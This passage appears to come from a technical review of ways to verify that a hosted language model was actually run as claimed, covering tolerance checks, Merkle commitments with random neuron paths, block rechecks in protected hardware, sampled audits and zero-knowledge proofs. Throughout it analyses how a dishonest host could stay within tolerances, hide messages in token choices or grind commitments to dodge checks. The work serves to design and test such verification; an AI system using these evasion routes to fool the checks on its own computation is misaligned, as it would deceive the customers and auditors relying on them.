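The worst case requires nearly all the rounding errors to go in the same direction, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic limit, in which γ_k is about 4u√k. For 4,096 numbers, this limit is 16 times tighter than the worst-case one, and under its assumptions it fails less than 0.07% of the time. In their method, the parties to a dispute first narrow it down to one operation whose inputs they agree on, because the permitted error would grow too large if either limit were carried through the whole model.

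Even for one operation, the calculated limits are loose. Yao and colleagues ran the same models on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100, and found that the measured differences for language models were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits. They therefore added a second set of thresholds, based on the largest differences between any two GPUs, multiplied by three for safety. If an operation's result is within the calculated limit, a committee can repeat the operation and vote using the measured thresholds. This check is tighter, but it again depends on a sample of hardware and requires most of the committee to be honest.

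To test the thresholds, Yao and colleagues simulated a host that slightly changes the output of every operation to make the model choose a different token. On Qwen3-8B, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded within the worst-case limits and up to 2.4% within the probabilistic ones. None succeeded within the measured thresholds, and none of 1,000 honest runs caused a false alarm.

The attacks had difficult targets, though. On average, the attacks on Qwen3-8B within the tightest measured thresholds narrowed the gap between the original token's score and the target's by about 0.8. That was only about 4% of the gap, so the target tokens must have started about 20 points behind. An attacker who needed only to change some tokens would choose positions where the top two tokens already had close scores. In the text that Cooper and colleagues measured, the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, so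 a change of 0.8 could probably switch the token at several percent of positions. The tests are therefore good evidence that an attacker can't force an arbitrary answer, but weak evidence that it can't hide a message.

All these tests used 32-bit arithmetic, while hosted language models usually run in BF16, whose unit roundoff u is 2^-8, or 65,536 times that of 32-bit arithmetic. GPUs normally keep running totals in 32 bits, so the error doesn't grow by that factor at every step, but rounding each result to BF16 can still change it by up to 0.4%. The thresholds would have to allow for that, so an attacker could alter results more without being detected.

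### Mixed hardware and room to cheat

A tolerance check works where exact recomputation would be impractical, such as when a host uses several types of GPU, changes its batch sizes from moment to moment and updates its libraries without recording each change. The verifier can check a finished reply in one prefill pass, on hardware it already has. A few hundred or a few thousand tokens may be enough for a customer to tell whether a host has quantised an open model.

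A covert adversary, however, can make any change that keeps the results within the accepted range. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest A100 runs and H200 runs with an 8-bit cache both averaged a *DiFR* score of 0.02 before the verifier capped extreme values. A verifier that accepts A100s as honest therefore needs thousands of tokens to detect a host that saves memory by compressing the cache. Undeclared requests in a batch are even harder to detect, because in Cankaya's tests their effect was no larger than the ordinary difference between two types of GPU.

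The host can also check its own replies before sending them. It could write a reply with a cheaper model, score it against the genuine model in a single prefill pass, and regenerate only from the points where the score is too high. The wider the tolerance, the more of the cheaper model's tokens it can keep. Token-DiFR limits this more than TOPLOC does, since most tokens must still match those the genuine model would choose with the given seed.

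A verifier can leave less room for cheating by setting a separate threshold for each type of GPU and engine. The host would then have to declare which GPU type and engine it used for each request, but it wouldn't need to log every batch size. The verifier could also use the tolerance check to screen many replies and recompute only the flagged ones exactly. This would clear honest hosts of false alarms if they had kept the records needed for exact recomputation, but it wouldn't reveal cheating that stayed within the tolerance.

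## Committing to a computation and checking parts of it

For both exact recomputation and tolerance checks, the verifier has to run the model again. A verifier with less computing power can ask the server to commit to its intermediate values, and then check only a few of them:

1. The model provider publishes a hash of the correct weights.
2. The server answers a request, hashes its intermediate values into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the reply.
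3. The verifier picks some positions at random.
4. The server reveals the values at those positions, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes the steps between the revealed values.

The server has to send the root before it learns which positions will be checked, as with the tensor hash in exact recomputation. Otherwise, it could run the genuine model only for audits. The root prevents the server from changing the values later but doesn't show that they are correct, so the verifier recomputes some of the steps.

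### Random paths through a network

Anchuri and colleagues check individual neurons. A neuron's activation is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

where the sum runs over the neurons that feed into it (its parents), w_ij are the weights and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The verifier starts at a random neuron in the output layer. The server reveals that neuron's activation, its parents' activations and the weights between them, and the verifier checks the equation. It then moves to a random parent and repeats the check until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

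The check follows a path through every layer because the researchers found that two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Checking isolated neurons would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the wrong model had been run.

Suppose an output neuron has two parents with activations 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The correct activation is 4. If the server reports 5 instead, it can make the equation hold by changing the second parent's activation from 3 to 4. The second parent's equation then fails unless the server also changes that neuron's parents, and so on back to the input. The verifier detects the change only if its path goes through the second parent, which happens with probability 1/2.

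The chance is much smaller in wider layers. If the server alters one neuron in a layer of N, a single path has at most a 1/N chance of detecting the change. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 18,900 independent paths for a 99% chance. At 3.4 megabytes per path, that is 64 gigabytes, several times the size of the model in the speed test.

The design therefore mainly targets a server that runs a different model and records its trace honestly. It assumes trace separation, as Anchuri and colleagues call it, which means that if two models' outputs differ by more than a set amount, their traces also differ by more than a set amount, except with a small probability ε_sep. If the path test fails to detect a trace difference that large with probability at most ε_tst, a substitute model goes undetected with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst.

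They tested the assumption on small image classifiers, the Llama-2-7B base model and the chat model trained from it. The weights of the two Llama models differ by about 5%. Across 25 texts, the average difference between their activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

However, this measurement compares the genuine model's activations with those that the genuine weights produce from the substitute's values. The verifier can't make that comparison because it doesn't have the genuine trace. It can only check whether the server's trace is consistent with the weights and the input. If a server ran the genuine model on another prompt, its activations could be far from the correct ones, yet every equation above the input layer would hold. The researchers' attempts to forge traces have the same limitation. In about 3.5 million path evaluations of one attack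 on Llama-2, the difference never fell below 0.373, but a large difference doesn't by itself mean that the path test would reject the trace.

If trace separation fails, the server can commit to the honest trace of the wrong model and pass. This seems most likely with a quantised copy, whose outputs stay close to the original's. The verifier also has to allow for ordinary rounding, and that allowance may be large enough to include the differences caused by quantisation. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantised models to future work.

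The method is fast because the server only hashes numbers it has already computed. For Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM, which produces a full cryptographic proof, took 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to verify, though its proof was much smaller, at 183 kilobytes compared with 3.4 megabytes. About half of the 3.4 megabytes consists of weights, which a model provider checking its own model already has. If a client audited a proprietary model, each audit would reveal some of the weights to the client.

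Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two servers that give different answers, at least one of them honest. Each server commits to its activations in a fixed order, and each entry includes a hash of all earlier entries. A referee compares the middle entries, keeps the half that contains the first disagreement and repeats. For a trace of 50 million activations, this takes about 26 rounds. The referee then recomputes a single neuron. But if two honest servers use different GPUs, their first disagreement may be a rounding difference, so the method needs either bit-identical results or a tolerance for each operation, like the one in *TAO*.

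### Blocks of layers, rechecked in protected hardware

AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, keeps the weights secret by doing the check on the provider's premises, inside a protected environment on a CPU. The provider divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers and commits to the activations at each boundary. The client picks a block. The protected program loads that block's weights and recorded input, checks their hashes, and recomputes the output ŷ. It accepts the recorded output y if

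‖ŷ − y‖₂ / ‖y‖₂ ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. Only one block has to fit into protected memory, which was limited to 16 gigabytes on the test machine.

A block's input is the previous block's output, so if the previous block was computed incorrectly, the input can be wrong even though its hash matches. The chain begins with the client's own input, and the weights must match a hash that the provider published earlier. If the final output is wrong by more than the tolerances allow, at least one block in the chain must fail its check.

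A provider that wants to avoid detection would put the whole alteration into one block. Dividing Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers into blocks of four gives eight blocks, so a client that checks one at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding the alteration. Replacing the entire model is much easier to detect, because nearly every block should fail the check. The client must also hide any pattern in the positions it checks. If it always checks the same ones, the provider can learn this from when and how the protected program runs.

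On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, recording increased response time by 4% to 15%, and checking took 6 to 27 seconds. The provider stored 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request, but the requests must have been very short, because one boundary of Qwen3-14B takes about 10 kilobytes per token in 16-bit numbers. A 5,000-token prompt would need about 50 megabytes for each boundary stored.

The tolerance causes a more serious problem. The researchers calculated the smallest changes to the activations that would alter the model's prediction. In BF16, many of these were about as small as the ordinary differences between GPU and CPU results, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. A provider would have little time to calculate such a change while a client waits, but the researchers don't count that as a security guarantee. They recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for verifying inference because it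 reduces the ordinary differences by three to four orders of magnitude. Their default is BF16, so the overhead of 4% to 15% probably doesn't include the extra computation that 32-bit arithmetic requires.

### Checking a random sample of requests

A verifier can also save work by checking only a few requests, each in full. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on one in a million would save almost no money.

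For each request, the server records the scores behind every discrete choice, such as which token comes next or which subnetwork a mixture-of-experts model uses. It sends a commitment to these scores with the reply. The scores take up about a kilobyte per token, and the server can delete them if nobody asks for an audit within a set time. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the reply. The server must then prove how far the recorded scores are from those of a full-precision reference model.

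The reference run makes the same discrete choices as the server, so the two runs stay comparable. At each step, the scheme measures the total variation distance between the two runs' probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. It flags a reply if too many steps have a large distance.

The table shows how often the distance exceeded 0.1, and how many replies the auditor flagged on three sets of questions. FP8 is an 8-bit format. The smaller substitutes were Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B.

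| Claimed model | What ran | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The same model in BF16 | 0.017% | None observed |
| Llama 3 70B | FP8 version | 1.7% | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Smaller model | 11% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model in BF16 | 0.17% | None observed |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 version | 4.8% | 1.3% to 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Smaller model | 28% | 96% to 97% |

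Few FP8 replies are flagged because the threshold for flagging is strict. Guo and colleagues estimate that it flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000. They tested only thousands of replies, so this figure comes from a statistical model of rare events, not direct observation.

If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor flags 1% of the altered replies, each audit has a 0.1% chance of flagging an altered reply. About 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag. But Guo and colleagues accept up to three flags a day to protect honest providers. With 3,000 audits in a day, this lowers the chance of catching the cheating provider that day to about 35%. Over a month, the auditor would almost certainly catch the provider.

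The argument is much weaker for other motives. An administrator who wants to change one customer's answers may alter only one request in 10,000. Even if audits flagged every altered reply they checked, 3,000 random audits would have only a 26% chance of catching one. If they flagged only 1% of the altered replies they checked, the chance would fall to 0.3%.

The same sampling could in principle expose a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated. Guo and colleagues argue that such tokens are equivalent to extra steps in a different model, but they didn't test this case separately.

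The paper presents the scheme as needing no trusted hardware, and the design allows cryptographic proofs, but the prototype audits a request by repeating it in 32-bit arithmetic inside a protected virtual machine on a CPU. Recording and committing to the scores reduced the server's throughput by at most 1%. Each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as inference on the GPU, so 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. The total audit time doesn't grow with traffic, so it is a small addition for a service with a billion requests a day, but a service with 100,000 would spend far more time on audits than on ordinary requests.

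### Proofs of the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server show that it did a whole computation correctly without revealing secret data such as the weights. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. A simpler test works for matrix products. To check that C = AB, a verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass.

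The test needs exact arithmetic because rounding alone can make A(Br) differ from Cr. Existing proof systems for language models therefore generally prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which Guo and colleagues describe as inefficient on modern GPUs.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the first system that efficiently proves a complete reply rather than a single token or component. The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent model family from Google. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At these proving speeds, a 500-token reply takes about three minutes for GPT-2 and six for Gemma 3. Using several machines raised the throughput to up to 1,855 tokens a minute. For comparison, a single H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary engine generated more than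 50,000 tokens a minute in the *LLM-42* tests.

Gailly and colleagues say the new system is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier ones and loses no significant accuracy. Several of them work at Lagrange Labs, which developed the system, so an independent measurement would be useful. A provider could prove selected replies from small models, but even at the reported speed, proving every reply from a large model would take far more computation than generating the replies.

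### Does FlashProve-Next remove the need for integers?

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint dated November 2026, claims to prove replies from an ordinary, unmodified engine. It argues that integer proofs have a more serious problem than computational overhead, because the integer model can choose a different token from the real one, and then an honest provider can't prove its own reply. Each such failure also depends on hidden activations, so the failures would leak information.

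Song's system records tensors while the engine runs in its normal number format. Afterwards, it commits to the trace and checks a random sample of operations inside a zero-knowledge proof. Each check starts from the engine's recorded inputs and allows only the rounding error of that operation, so errors don't build up across layers.

In one mode, a hash of the commitment determines the sample, so no verifier has to be online. A dishonest provider could exploit this by changing a random value in its commitment until the sample missed the faults. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the faults is 2^-105, so the provider's chance of success after 2^64 attempts is at most 2^-41. The system uses three groups of 105 checks, 315 in total.

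This guarantee applies only at or above the threshold. By default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that common ways of saving money affect nearly the whole computation. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes almost every operation wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output, which a malicious administrator might want to make. Song also estimates that a contrived attack on the design's internal checks could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong.

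The evidence supports less than the stated aim:

- The main complete test used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, in a mode with a weaker guarantee than the one described above.
- The test on a model with 30 billion parameters took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one type of check and used public weights.
- For the version of the prover behind these results, Song has yet to complete the argument that the proof reveals nothing secret.

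Song had a computer check many of the mathematical arguments, which makes errors in those steps unlikely but can't show that real GPU programs stay within the assumed rounding limits. In Song's tests, none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication was wrongly rejected. If the blocks are independent, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 1.6 per million. With 315 checks per reply, up to one in about 2,000 honest replies would then fail, while Song aims for one in a million. The measurements alone don't support that target, so it also relies on the assumed rounding limits. The design is promising, but it is the work of a single researcher, and no independent group appears to have tested it.

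### What a valid trace leaves open

Such proofs are limited because, as Song writes, the claim is "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". A host could send the prompt and the weights to a machine in another country, run the correct model there and commit to the result. Every check would pass, even though the host had broken its promise about where the data would stay. The checks would also pass if another process on the server copied the weights, or if the GPU handled undeclared requests between the declared ones.

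Checking only the activations would also miss the attack described for TOPLOC, in which a small model writes the reply and the genuine model only processes the finished text. Song's system also checks whether each token follows from the agreed sampling rule. If every token does, and the host couldn't choose the random seed, the client has received the reply the genuine model would have given, and the small model has only sped up its generation.
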